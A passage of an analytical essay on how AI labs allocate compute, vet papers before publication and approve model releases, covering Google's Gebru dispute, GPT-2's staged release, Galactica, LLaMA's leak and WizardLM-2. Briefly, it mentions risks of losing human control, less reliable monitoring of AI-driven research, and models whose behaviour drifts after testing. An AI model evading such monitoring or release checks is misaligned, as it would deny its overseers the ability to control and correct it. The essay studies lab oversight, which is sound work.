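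The remaining exceptions have become harder to protect. In August 2026 Hassabis gave up running DeepMind, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, who already led Gemini, took over with the final say on major decisions. Dean and Oriol Vinyals, Gemini's original technical leads, resigned at the same time. Some staff under the leaders who left had had "a rare degree of agency" to do research not directly related to training Gemini, according to *Google’s DeepMind shakeup reflects drive to make Gemini an AI leader*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express. Google did not immediately tell them what would happen to their projects.

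### The dispute over OpenAI's priorities

OpenAI's researchers also apply for compute credits, but to top executives. *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, a Financial Times report published in The Irish Times in February 2026, cites ten current and former employees who said the company had shifted resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. People close to OpenAI said it often refused requests from researchers working on other subjects, or gave them too little compute to test their ideas. The teams behind its video and image generators felt neglected. One former senior employee said OpenAI was willing in theory to do other research, but anyone who tried it "always felt like a second-class citizen".

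Jerry Tworek's case was the most prominent. He had spent seven years at OpenAI and had led its work on "reasoning" models. He wanted to study continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from new data without losing what it learned before. People close to him said that OpenAI's leaders refused his requests for more compute and staff, and that this ended in a stand-off with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Others familiar with the dispute said that Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's scientific approach and thought OpenAI's existing language models were more promising. Tworek left in January 2026.

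OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, rejected this account. He told the Financial Times that long-term, foundational research still took most of OpenAI's compute and investment, "with hundreds of bottom-up projects" on questions beyond any single product.

The two sides contradict each other less than they appear to. OpenAI could have hundreds of bottom-up projects and still give most of them very little compute. Chen also spoke of "foundational" research, which can include a lot of work on language models, while the employees' complaints concerned research on other subjects. And if the account is right, Pachocki was choosing between two long-term research ideas when he refused Tworek's request, rather than choosing a product over research.

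OpenAI did face pressure to concentrate, though. In December 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" over the need to improve ChatGPT after Google's Gemini 3 outperformed OpenAI's model on independent tests. OpenAI has since dropped several projects it regarded as "side quests", including its video generator, Sora, and put more into coding tools for businesses, according to DT Next's *High-wire act*.

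### What the spending figures can settle

Chen's claim about the majority of compute is partly testable. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, has estimated OpenAI's compute spending in 2024, mainly from investor documents that journalists saw. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development (R&D) and another $1.8 billion on running its models for users. Only about $500 million of the R&D money went to final training runs, which produce the models that a company releases.

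The other $4.5 billion also paid for trial runs to prepare for a big run, for generating artificial training data, and for models that OpenAI never released, so it can't all be counted as exploratory research. A researcher who spends six months running experiments on small versions of the next ChatGPT model may not have chosen the question they were meant to answer.

On these figures, OpenAI's total compute bill was $6.8 billion, so a majority would be more than $3.4 billion. Chen's statement could be true for 2024 only if about three-quarters of the $4.5 billion went to long-term, foundational research. That is plausible if he counts most experiments on language models as such research, but much less plausible if he means research with no link to the next release. OpenAI's documents list research compute separately, and Epoch puts it at $2 billion, or less than 30 percent of the total. But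 Epoch does not know how OpenAI separates research from training, so it combines them.

A more recent comparison suggests that OpenAI's split was not unusual. Two Chinese AI companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose their R&D compute spending when they went public in January 2026. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated the cost of the two companies' final runs and compared both companies with OpenAI.

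| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

These figures are shares of spending. Experiments leave chips idle more often than a final run does, because jobs fail and researchers stop to fix them, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of the computation than of the spending.

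There are newer totals for OpenAI's compute spending, but no newer breakdown. Epoch AI cites projections that OpenAI would spend about $9 billion on R&D compute in 2025, and reports that the company committed to about $50 billion of compute of all kinds for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. So the researchers who told the Financial Times about refused requests were working at a company whose R&D compute had probably almost doubled in a year. Their projects may well have needed more compute too, but the refusals seem to result more from OpenAI's priorities than from a shrinking budget.

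How a lab divides its compute between experiments and final training runs doesn't show who chose the experiments. A lab could spend 90 percent of its R&D compute on experiments that three executives chose.

### Meta, xAI and Anthropic

FAIR lost its position when Meta reorganised its AI teams. In June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in the data-labelling company Scale AI and hired its 28-year-old chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Yann LeCun, FAIR's founding director, who had reported to Meta's chief product officer, now reported to Wang. In October Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division. In November LeCun told colleagues that he planned to leave and start a company (Smith, 2025, *The rise of Yann LeCun*). Earlier that year, former employees had said that FAIR was "dying a slow death" as Meta favoured commercial teams.

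LeCun disagreed with Meta about what to build. Mark Zuckerberg wanted to release language models and products quickly, particularly after Meta's Llama 4 disappointed. LeCun thought that language models would never reason and plan as people do. He preferred "world models", systems that learn how their surroundings behave from video and spatial data, which he expected to take about a decade to mature. FAIR had promised to let researchers set their own agendas, and LeCun could once have pursued his approach there despite the disagreement. But a company that is buying huge amounts of compute for one approach has little reason to give that approach's chief critic an equal share to pursue a different one.

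xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, abolished the job title "researcher" in July 2025 and made all of its technical staff engineers. Musk dismissed the old title as a relic of academia. LeCun, who was still at Meta, replied that research and engineering are different activities, that companies need to judge them by different criteria, and that those that do not may lose their breakthroughs. The title matters less than his point about criteria. A lab can call someone an engineer and let her choose her own problems. If it judges her only by what she ships, however, she has little reason to spend a month on a test that might delay a release.

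In its job advertisements, Anthropic describes AI research as "big science" and says its staff work as one team on a few large efforts. An applicant can therefore expect less freedom to choose research directions than Google Brain used to offer. The advertisements do not explain who divides the compute among those efforts or what happens to a researcher whose idea fits none of them.

### Leaving to control the chips

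Several researchers have started companies partly so that they could decide how to use their compute. Dai founded Elorian to work on visual reasoning. Ioannis Antonoglou, who had worked on DeepMind's Go-playing system AlphaGo and later on Gemini, thought Google was giving too little compute to the later stages of training. He and his DeepMind colleague Misha Laskin believed in reinforcement learning but weren't sure Google would pursue it. They left in 2024 to found ReflectionAI.

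When Goldie was about to leave, Google offered her more compute to stay. She left anyway and founded Ricursive Intelligence with another DeepMind researcher, Azalia Mirhoseini. She told Bloomberg that after raising $335 million, they had about as much compute as Google had offered her. She particularly liked not having to ask "10 layers above me for permission".

Some researchers who leave a company still depend on it for funding and computing. Dean and Vinyals founded Discovery Loop with two other senior Google researchers to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. Google's parent company, Alphabet, is a founding investor, and Google Cloud supplies the computing, according to the Chinese journalist 肖 (2026) in *谷歌AI人事动荡*.

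These founders regained strategic autonomy, but they also removed most of the people who could refuse them. Goldie's ten layers existed to ration chips, and nothing suggests that any of them checked for danger. Still, at a small company where the two founders agree on an experiment, an employee who thinks it reckless can appeal only to the investors. For now, the startups' smaller budgets limit what they can train.

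### What researchers still decide

The autonomy that researchers at Google and OpenAI have lost is mostly strategic. A researcher on Gemini can still choose a method, write the code and decide which experiment to try next. OpenAI's staff may even have gained operational autonomy. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers are running more experiments because AI agents now do much of the coding, while people still set the research priorities.

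The two kinds of autonomy are harder to separate when compute is scarce. Operational autonomy depends on the resources the organisation provides, and an AI lab can change those halfway through a project. The researchers whose work Google paused in 2024 kept their problem and their method but could not continue. An OpenAI researcher who can propose any topic but must then apply to executives for enough compute to test it is in much the same position as Bailyn's unhappy scientists.

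### Whether anyone asks about risk

Brain's market did not require anyone to ask whether a project was dangerous. As Dai, Goldie and Luan describe it, a researcher needed only enough credits. Teammates who lent theirs might ask what the job was for, but they had no duty to, and some were asleep when their credits were used. The market did hold back the largest jobs, because so many colleagues had to give up their own work first. This may have delayed Google's largest language models by years, though for reasons unrelated to safety.

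When a lab allocates compute centrally, somebody has to compare the projects before handing out the chips. That person could also ask what might go wrong and refuse the request. In principle this is oversight, since an executive who does not run a project can stop it.

Central control of research works least well for the most important projects, because the executives who allocate compute are usually also responsible for the company's main model. At DeepMind, Kavukcuoglu has the final say and also runs Gemini. A small team with an odd idea must convince someone outside the team, but Kavukcuoglu is deciding on his own project when he approves the largest training runs. A lab can therefore have strict central control of research and still have no independent check on its most powerful model.

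The public accounts of how Google and OpenAI allocate compute all concern which work gets priority. Bloomberg quotes Google as saying that it balances customers' and users' needs against long-term investments in research. Chen defended OpenAI's allocation by pointing to how much research it supports. Tworek's request seems to have failed on scientific grounds, even though continual learning raises an obvious safety problem, because a model that keeps learning after its release may no longer behave as it did when the lab tested it.

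Resource allocation can also push a lab towards dangerous research. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin holds no executive title, but one person with knowledge of his efforts told Reuters that he has used his influence to push resources towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human help. The Indian Express carried the claim, and Google declined to comment. If the source is right, Brin is influencing where resources go without formal responsibility for the results. Many of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed thought recursive self-improvement was dangerous.

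OpenAI has come closer to linking resources to risk. It wrote in September 2026 that rapid recursive self-improvement was not necessarily something to pursue, and that whether to proceed must depend on its ability to preserve human control. The same month, Pachocki warned that labs might have to slow down, because AI is doing more of the research and people can monitor it less reliably (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research*). OpenAI's chief scientist thus worries about risk and has already prevailed in a dispute over resources. But a principle and one man's concern are not a safety process, which would specify which requests for compute need a review and who, other than the people running the project, carries it out.

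Central control can also deprive safety research of compute. A Brain researcher with credits could spend them on studying model failures without having to convince anyone that the work would improve the next product. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work out how to control AI systems more capable than people, and promised it a fifth of the compute the company had secured by then. OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, wrote when he resigned that it had sometimes struggled to get compute. Credits that only safety researchers could spend, and that no product team could take back, would have protected them better than the promise did.

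## From open publication to company review of papers

*Pre-publication review* is a company's check of a paper before its authors may submit it to a conference or post it online. In the peer control that Merton described, fellow experts judge whether a finding is true. Company reviewers include managers, lawyers and press officers, who also consider how the paper might affect the company.

Google reviewed papers even while it advertised its researchers' freedom. Reuters' *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020) cites eight current and former employees who said the standard review looked for pitfalls such as disclosed trade secrets. Few academics would object to such a narrow check, but the reviews that Google and other labs have added since go much further.

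### How a paper gets through review

Google's 2020 procedure is the best documented, because both sides of a dispute over one paper described it. Jeff Dean, who then ran Google's AI research, set out the rules in an email to staff, printed in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. Authors had to submit every paper meant for an outside venue for review and allow two weeks for it. A "cross functional team" read the paper and could approve it, find it unsuitable or ask for changes, which Dean said was common.

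From June 2020, researchers also had to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing certain "sensitive topics". This gave people outside research a say over a project before a paper was written, so the publication rule also limited which projects researchers could choose.

Authors had little recourse if the company refused to approve a paper. Timnit Gebru, the researcher at the centre of the dispute, wrote that her manager could read her the objections from a confidential document, but she could not learn who had written them or what process the writers had followed. She sent a detailed reply and got no response. Dean and another executive made the final decision, and neither his account nor hers mentions anyone else she could appeal to.

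Conference reviewers are usually anonymous too, but authors get the reviews in writing and can often answer them. If one conference rejects a paper, the scientist can also send it to another, whereas a company's refusal applies to every conference and journal.

### GPT-2 and the safety case for secrecy

OpenAI, which had recruited researchers with a promise of openness, was the first of these labs to make a prominent public argument for withholding research on safety grounds. In its April 2018 charter, it said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing, while sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important.

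In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several plausible paragraphs from a short prompt. It published a paper about the model and released a small version with 124 million parameters. It withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters, along with the training data and training code, because it feared that people would use the model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full version in November. By then OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

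Many researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, or had found a clever way to advertise. The absence of misuse doesn't settle the matter, since it could mean that the model was harmless or that the delay gave people time to prepare. The delay also didn't fully restrict access, because OpenAI had described its method in the paper. Two graduate students from Brown University released their own version of the full model in August, more than two months before OpenAI did.

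Still, OpenAI said publicly what it was withholding and why, so outsiders could dispute its reasons. Labs that withhold work do not usually disclose this much.

### Google's sensitive topics

Google listed dozens of sensitive topics. Those Reuters named included bias in Google's own services, the oil industry, China, Israel, COVID-19, religion, self-driving vehicles and systems that recommend content. Google told staff that "seemingly inoffensive projects" increasingly raised ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues. Although Google cited ethical issues, the topics Reuters named seem to cover what might embarrass the company or get it sued more than they cover dangerous methods.

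Google's reviewers changed at least three papers in 2020 to make its technology look less bad. A senior manager told the authors working on one paper, about recommendation systems such as YouTube's, to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that this did not mean hiding the real challenges. The draft had raised concerns that these systems can promote disinformation, unfair results and political polarization. The published version said instead that they can promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content, and the authors removed every reference to Google products. In another paper, the authors softened a passage about mistakes by Google Translate.

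The third paper, *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, showed that a language model can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from its training material, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. Its review involved more than 100 emails. One of its authors, Nicholas Carlini, later told hundreds of colleagues that company lawyers had made "deeply insidious" edits, as Dastin and Dave reported in *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt* (2021). He wrote that the lawyers had changed "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks", and had required the authors to delete the finding about copyrighted content. Google replied that it had no issue with the paper's subject and had corrected legal terms that the authors used inaccurately.

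The three papers that reporters learned about are few compared with the more than 1,000 projects that Google's researchers had published in a year, by Dean's count. More than 200 of those projects were about developing AI responsibly. But there may be cases that reporters didn't learn about, and researchers who know that a topic is sensitive may avoid it or soften the draft themselves.

### The dispute over Timnit Gebru's paper

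Gebru co-led Google's ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. In 2020 she and colleagues at Google worked with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, on a paper about the dangers of large language models. According to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020), the draft described four risks: the energy and money that training consumes, the prejudice in training data too large for anyone to inspect, the diversion of research effort from other approaches, and how easily fluent text can mislead people. Google was already using one of these models in its search engine.

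Dean objected that the authors had shared the paper only a day before the conference deadline and had submitted it without waiting for the reviewers. He also thought it ignored relevant research, including work on more efficient models and on reducing bias. He later told staff that it was a problem to cite environmental data "off by close to a factor of a hundred". When Google told Gebru to retract the paper, she demanded, among other things, the names of everyone consulted in the review, and said she would leave on an agreed date if she did not get them. Dean says Google accepted her resignation.

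Gebru says Google fired her. She wrote that she had told the public relations and policy teams about the paper before writing it, and had sent it to more than 30 researchers for comment. For two months, the teams sent her only requests for updates. Then her manager's manager called a meeting at a few hours' notice and told her to retract the paper within about a week.

Other Google employees disputed Dean's procedural complaint. Samy Bengio, who managed Gebru, and a subject expert had approved the paper, according to a staff letter reported in VentureBeat's *Researchers are starting to refuse to review Google AI papers* (2020). Short notice was also normal, according to staff figures cited in Vice's *Google's firing of an ethics researcher shows the limits*, in which 41 percent of approvals came after the deadline. If those figures are right, Google was enforcing a rule it often let other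 authors break.

The scientific complaint is harder to dismiss. If Dean was right that the emissions figure was wrong by a factor of a hundred, the error was serious, although Gebru defended the citation by saying that many of Google's peers had used the same source. But conference reviewers are there to catch this kind of error. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, said the company had always checked his submissions for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. Google seems to have applied an unusually academic standard to a paper that criticised one of its most important technologies.

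Dean also said publicly that highlighting risks without methods to mitigate them "misses the mark", according to Information Age's *Google sacks AI expert over research paper*. Requiring mitigation methods before publication makes a problem that nobody can yet solve harder to report than one with a convenient fix, though it is reasonable to want such methods from a product team.

Google failed to stop the paper. A version appeared online in early 2021 without Google's name, listing one author as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". Bender had already given a copy to MIT Technology Review and asked it not to name her Google co-authors because they might suffer for it. She had tenure, and said the episode showed the value of academic freedom. A co-author at a university can thus weaken a company's control over a paper. This is one way close ties between labs and universities have helped outsiders learn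 about risks.

Nearly 2,700 Google employees signed a letter supporting Gebru, and some outside academics began refusing to review Google's papers. In February 2021 Dean admitted to staff that the sensitive topics review "is and was confusing". Google promised a questionnaire to assess each project's risk and said that most papers would not need extra vetting. Dastin and Dave did not report that it announced an independent appeal at that meeting. Google fired Mitchell the same week for moving files outside the company.

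### Rivals become the reason

In 2020 Google's reviewers mostly worried about lawsuits and the company's reputation. By 2025 the labs also wanted to keep their ideas from one another.

Seven current and former scientists told the Financial Times that Google DeepMind had introduced stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that researchers needed several approvals and faced a six-month embargo on papers the company considered strategic. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* quotes one researcher as saying they could not imagine DeepMind publishing the transformer paper now.

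A six-month delay is long in AI, but it protects a commercial lead without keeping the finding secret permanently. DeepMind blocked some other papers entirely, including papers with sensitive information about its Gemini models and comparisons that made Gemini look bad, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*. It also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. These papers matter most for oversight, because a company's customers and regulators have an interest in how its model fails.

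Meta tightened its publication rules a few months later. Six people told The Information that projects at FAIR now needed a stricter internal review before release, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules*. LeCun considered stepping down in September 2025, partly over another scientist's promotion. Meta wanted FAIR to spend more time on products and less on publishing results that other companies could use, according to heise online's *FAIR*. A Meta spokesperson replied that "we have not prevented researchers from publishing". Both accounts may be accurate, since an extra review can delay a paper and discourage its authors even if Meta never rejects it.

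### OpenAI's economic research

OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on the harm AI might do to jobs and the economy, according to four people cited in Wired's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. At least two economic researchers left in 2025, partly for this reason. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a farewell message that the team was torn between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*.

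OpenAI denied retreating and said it had only expanded the team's scope. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued in an internal memo that the company should build solutions as well as raise problems. Kwon's argument resembles Dean's in 2020 and has the same effect on findings that come without a remedy.

The reporting line gave the researchers some reason for suspicion. Economic research had once belonged to a team that studied whether OpenAI and the world were ready for very capable AI. OpenAI disbanded that team in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned (Fortune, 2024). The economists came under the company's chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, who reported to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs and a specialist in damage control, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. Brundage said he had left partly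 because so many people reviewed OpenAI's output, from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on everything important to him.

OpenAI continued to publish on the subject in 2026 with *The AI jobs transition framework*, a study of which jobs face disruption from AI. Its economists judged that many exposed jobs were more likely to change or expand than to disappear, according to Morningstar's *Even OpenAI's top economist thinks the AI job apocalypse is overstated*. They may well be right. The study shows that OpenAI's economists can publish on job risk, but because its findings are largely reassuring, it is a poor test of whether they could publish alarming ones.

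### What the labs allow in 2026

What the labs disclose in 2026 is better documented than their written rules. OpenAI still publishes a good deal of safety research. In October, when it defended firing three safety researchers, it cited papers on how well people can monitor a model's reasoning, tests it had made public, and the GPT-6 Astra *system card*, a document on a model's abilities and risks. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the statement.

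The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that Anthropic lets its staff share most information with the evaluation group METR, but not details of model architectures, which it considers likely to leak. OpenAI redacted some of the findings METR could share from a pilot study of OpenAI's safety systems. A company can therefore review publications by outside evaluators as well as by its own scientists.

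The most detailed public accounts of the rules at Google DeepMind and Meta still date from 2025. *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (October 2025), by the directors of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), repeats the account of the six-month embargo and adds that DeepMind no longer publishes technical details of its leading models. It also criticises labs for increasingly preferring company blogs to peer-reviewed papers. The directors are not neutral, since universities compete with the labs for talent and attention. But a blog post does bypass peer review, in which an independent expert can ask for another experiment.

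### How much companies still publish

Companies still publish a lot. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) from five companies and six American universities, covering January 2020 to March 2025. To avoid counting joint papers twice, they split each paper among institutions by authorship, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

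On this measure, the companies produced 1,527 papers and the universities 3,578. Google and DeepMind together produced 969 of the company papers, Microsoft 369, Meta and OpenAI 64 each, and Anthropic 62. Company papers received an average of 78 citations, compared with 22 for university papers. About 16 percent of the companies' papers concerned safety and reliability, compared with 12 percent of the universities' papers.

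Only 4 percent of the company papers, compared with 6 percent of the university papers, dealt with high-risk uses or problems that arise once people are using a model, such as medical advice, misinformation or persuasion. The gap is small and varies by subject. The percentages below are shares of each group's papers, calculated from the survey's counts.

| Subject | Company papers | University papers |
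|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Misinformation | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) |
| Invented facts and coding errors | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) |

Companies published relatively little on misinformation and medicine, but devoted twice as large a share of their papers as universities did to accuracy, which paying customers care about. This fits the idea that commercial interests shape what companies publish. It does not show that reviewers blocked anything, because suppressed studies and studies that nobody started are both missing from a survey of published papers. Universities also neglected most of these subjects, even though they have no company reviewers. Strauss and colleagues note that universities face another obstacle because only the companies have records of how people use the models.

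The 4 percent figure also depends on finding particular words in titles and abstracts, so it misses papers that describe the same subject in different words. More importantly, the survey leaves out system cards, where companies often report tests of deployment risks. But when Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, it published no such document for three weeks, and then only a simplified six-page one, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). Google had promised at an international summit the year before to report its models' capabilities and risks publicly.

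The survey found signs that publication fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. Stricter review may have contributed, but so may DeepMind's move from pure research to building Gemini. Strauss and colleagues call the decline broad-based, which suggests that DeepMind's rules explain only part of it.

### Whom the refusals protected

A paper lets outsiders test a company's claims. In November 2020 DeepMind announced that its AlphaFold system had solved a famous problem in biology. Quartz reported that scientists complained they could not judge the claim without a paper or the code. DeepMind promised to publish a paper. If a lab makes a similar announcement about safety and never publishes the evidence, outsiders cannot check the claim.

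Some research is safer unpublished. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) found 80 papers on safe AI development from Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024, and considered why others might never have appeared. An account of how a lab protects a model against misuse could help attackers get around the protection. Some safety techniques also make models more capable, so publishing them helps competitors and perhaps hostile governments. Delaney and colleagues add that researchers sometimes just don't want to write a paper.

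The academic norm of openness does not protect against a dangerous result, but a company reviewer can stop the paper before outsiders see it. Pre-publication review is a real safety process if the reviewer is looking for danger to the public.

The known cases suggest that reviewers were usually looking for something else.

| Work | What the company did | Whom this mainly protected |
|---|---|---|
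| GPT-2 | OpenAI delayed the full model for almost nine months | The public, by OpenAI's account |
| Google papers on recommendations and translation | Reviewers had criticism softened | Google |
| Google paper on extracting training data | Lawyers cut legal risks and mentions of Google technology | Google |
| Gebru's paper | Google ordered a retraction | Disputed: scientific standards or Google |
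| DeepMind's strategic papers | Embargo of up to six months | Google |
| Comparisons unflattering to Gemini | DeepMind held them back | Google |
| OpenAI's research on economic harm | Reluctance to publish, which OpenAI denies | OpenAI |

The extraction paper is the most revealing case. It explained how to get private data out of a language model, a method that a reviewer worried about misuse might want to delay publishing. Google published the method but removed the passages about breaking the law, which suggests that the lawyers' main concern was not what an attacker could do with the paper. Publishing the method was probably right, because developers needed to know about the leak.

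The table probably omits refusals that protected the public, so it doesn't show that company review never does so. Nearly all of these cases became known because a researcher objected. When a reviewer spots a dangerous detail and the authors agree to remove it, nobody has a reason to call a reporter, and describing the case would spread the danger.

A company can protect the public while protecting itself. An embargo on a more powerful training method keeps the method from careless developers as well as careful ones, whatever DeepMind's motive. This doesn't justify withholding a paper showing that Gemini performs worse than a rival, since users would be better off knowing.

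Outsiders could judge labs' publication decisions more easily if labs separated misuse review from legal and press review. People with expertise in misuse could decide whether a method is too dangerous to publish, while lawyers and press officers could comment on other matters but not block a finding about harm. A lab could also report how many papers it had withheld and why, without describing the methods, which is less detail than OpenAI gave about GPT-2 in 2019.

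## Models released as research and the review they received

Researchers who publish a paper about a model often want to release the model too, so that other scientists can check their results. The company then has to decide whether to let outsiders use it. This is harder than approving a paper, which a reviewer can read in an afternoon. Nobody can list everything a model might do, so the reviewer has to rely on tests.

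### How a lab approves a release

Microsoft (2023) told the British government that it and OpenAI had agreed on levels of capability that would trigger a review before a model's first release. The teams behind the model reported the risks they had found and what they had done about them, including the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. A joint Deployment Safety Board, which the two companies had set up in 2021, then reviewed their report. Microsoft ran a second review once the model was inside a product, because a product can have safeguards that the model alone lacks. Its Bing chatbot, for instance, limited how many messages a user could exchange with it in one session.

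OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, describes the tests in more detail. Before a release, OpenAI measures how much a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and how likely people are to lose control of it. It sorts the results into three tiers. A model reaches the second tier for weapons, for example, if it could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat. If the risk is still too high with safeguards in place, OpenAI does not release the model until it has added more safeguards. OpenAI relies mainly on monitoring after release to address manipulation of the public. It may consult outside experts but does not promise to.

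OpenAI's leaders, rather than the people who assess risk, make the final decision. A Safety Advisory Group receives a scorecard of risks and advises the leaders, according to a Sun Journal report on the 2024 launch of GPT-4o. The testing schedule for that model was tight. An OpenAI representative said the leaders had agreed to launch an earlier, already tested version if the tests turned up anything alarming. This was sensible, because a reviewer can refuse a model more easily when the launch can go ahead without it.

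None of these steps depends on whether the company charges for the model. But when a lab calls a release research, its staff tend to expect a small, expert audience that will forgive mistakes, so the launch seems to need less checking, and sometimes it does. A research release can also be slow and cautious, as OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 was. The danger depends on what the model can do, how many people use it and whether the company can withdraw it, and calling the release research doesn't determine any of these.

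### Meta's two research releases

In November 2022 Meta put online a public demonstration of Galactica, a language model for science trained on data including 48 million papers. Meta said the model could summarise academic literature, solve maths problems and write encyclopaedia articles, according to VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023). The model produced plausible falsehoods, some of them offensive, and Meta took the demonstration down after three days of criticism.

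Joelle Pineau, who led AI research at Meta, told VentureBeat that Galactica was "absolutely a research project". The team had put it on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and a researcher had tweeted about it. She called this a low-key release and said that people had wrongly expected a product that would write their papers. But *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can’t handle criticism of the work* (2022) quotes an MIT Technology Review report that Meta had encouraged everyone to try the demonstration.

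Pineau did not mention anyone outside the team who had to approve the launch, though there may have been someone. She said that Galactica came without a guide to responsible use, which Meta has since learned to provide. She also claimed that it invented facts less often than other models of the time. If so, testing only the model might not have prevented the trouble. A reviewer would also have had to examine what Meta was telling people it could do.

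Outside scientists ended up doing the review, and they did it quickly. They reviewed the result after it was public, much as Merton described peer control. Acting on their review was easy because Meta could switch the demonstration off, but the model itself was harder to withdraw. *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022) records that Papers with Code, the Meta group that ran the demonstration, still offered the model to researchers who wanted to reproduce the paper. The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* described the code as still available to anyone.

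Meta was more careful with its next language model, LLaMA, in February 2023. It licensed the model's parameters, or *weights*, for non-commercial research only, and researchers had to fill out a form to get them. When asked why, Yann LeCun said that after Galactica "people threw vitriol at our face". A week after the release, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, which let anyone get LLaMA without filling out the form.

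The application form could keep out people with no research purpose, but it could not make the model any safer in the hands of whoever got it next. The risk of a leak also grew with the number of approved applicants. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing the weights on, the chance that at least one would do so was about 10 percent with 100 approved applicants and 63 percent with 1,000. A lab that gives weights to many scientists should therefore review the model as if it were publishing the weights to everyone.

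In June 2023 two American senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to ask how Meta had assessed the risks of releasing its first Llama model, which was licensed only for research. The next month Meta released Llama 2 under a licence that allowed commercial use.

### A missed test at Microsoft

Meta's researchers may have had no formal test to pass, but the Microsoft researchers in Beijing who built WizardLM-2 missed one that their company required. They published the model in April 2024 and deleted it a few hours later. Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board had to approve any model before publication, and it tested whether a model would produce things like violent or disturbing content, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers*, which summarises a report by The Information.

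The team apologised publicly, explaining that it had not released a model for months and was "unfamiliar with the new release process", as quoted by Android Authority. It said it had "accidentally missed" the toxicity test and was hurrying to complete it.

This is believable, because the researchers gained nothing obvious by skipping a toxicity test that they could apparently finish quickly. They had also tested the model's performance thoroughly. In the WizardLM announcement, they called the largest version the best open-source model in their own evaluation of highly complex tasks. They had measured what other researchers would ask about, and researchers at conferences don't ask whether a team has completed its toxicity testing.

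The more serious fault was Microsoft's, because a team that had forgotten the rule could still upload the weights. The rule therefore depended on the memory of the people it was meant to check. If Microsoft had let only the safety board's staff publish models from the company's account, a team that forgot the test could not have released its model until someone ran it.

Deleting the model achieved little because several people had already downloaded it and posted copies, 404 Media reported in *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. Microsoft declined to comment. The consequences for the public were probably small, because the team had built WizardLM-2 on models that other companies had already published. Releasing a much more capable model by the same mistake would have been just as irreversible. The researchers left for the Chinese company Tencent in May 2025, according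 to *Tencent hires WizardLM team, a Microsoft AI group with an odd history* (Wiggers, 2025), but that was a year later, too long afterwards to blame on this episode without other evidence.

### ChatGPT as a "research preview"

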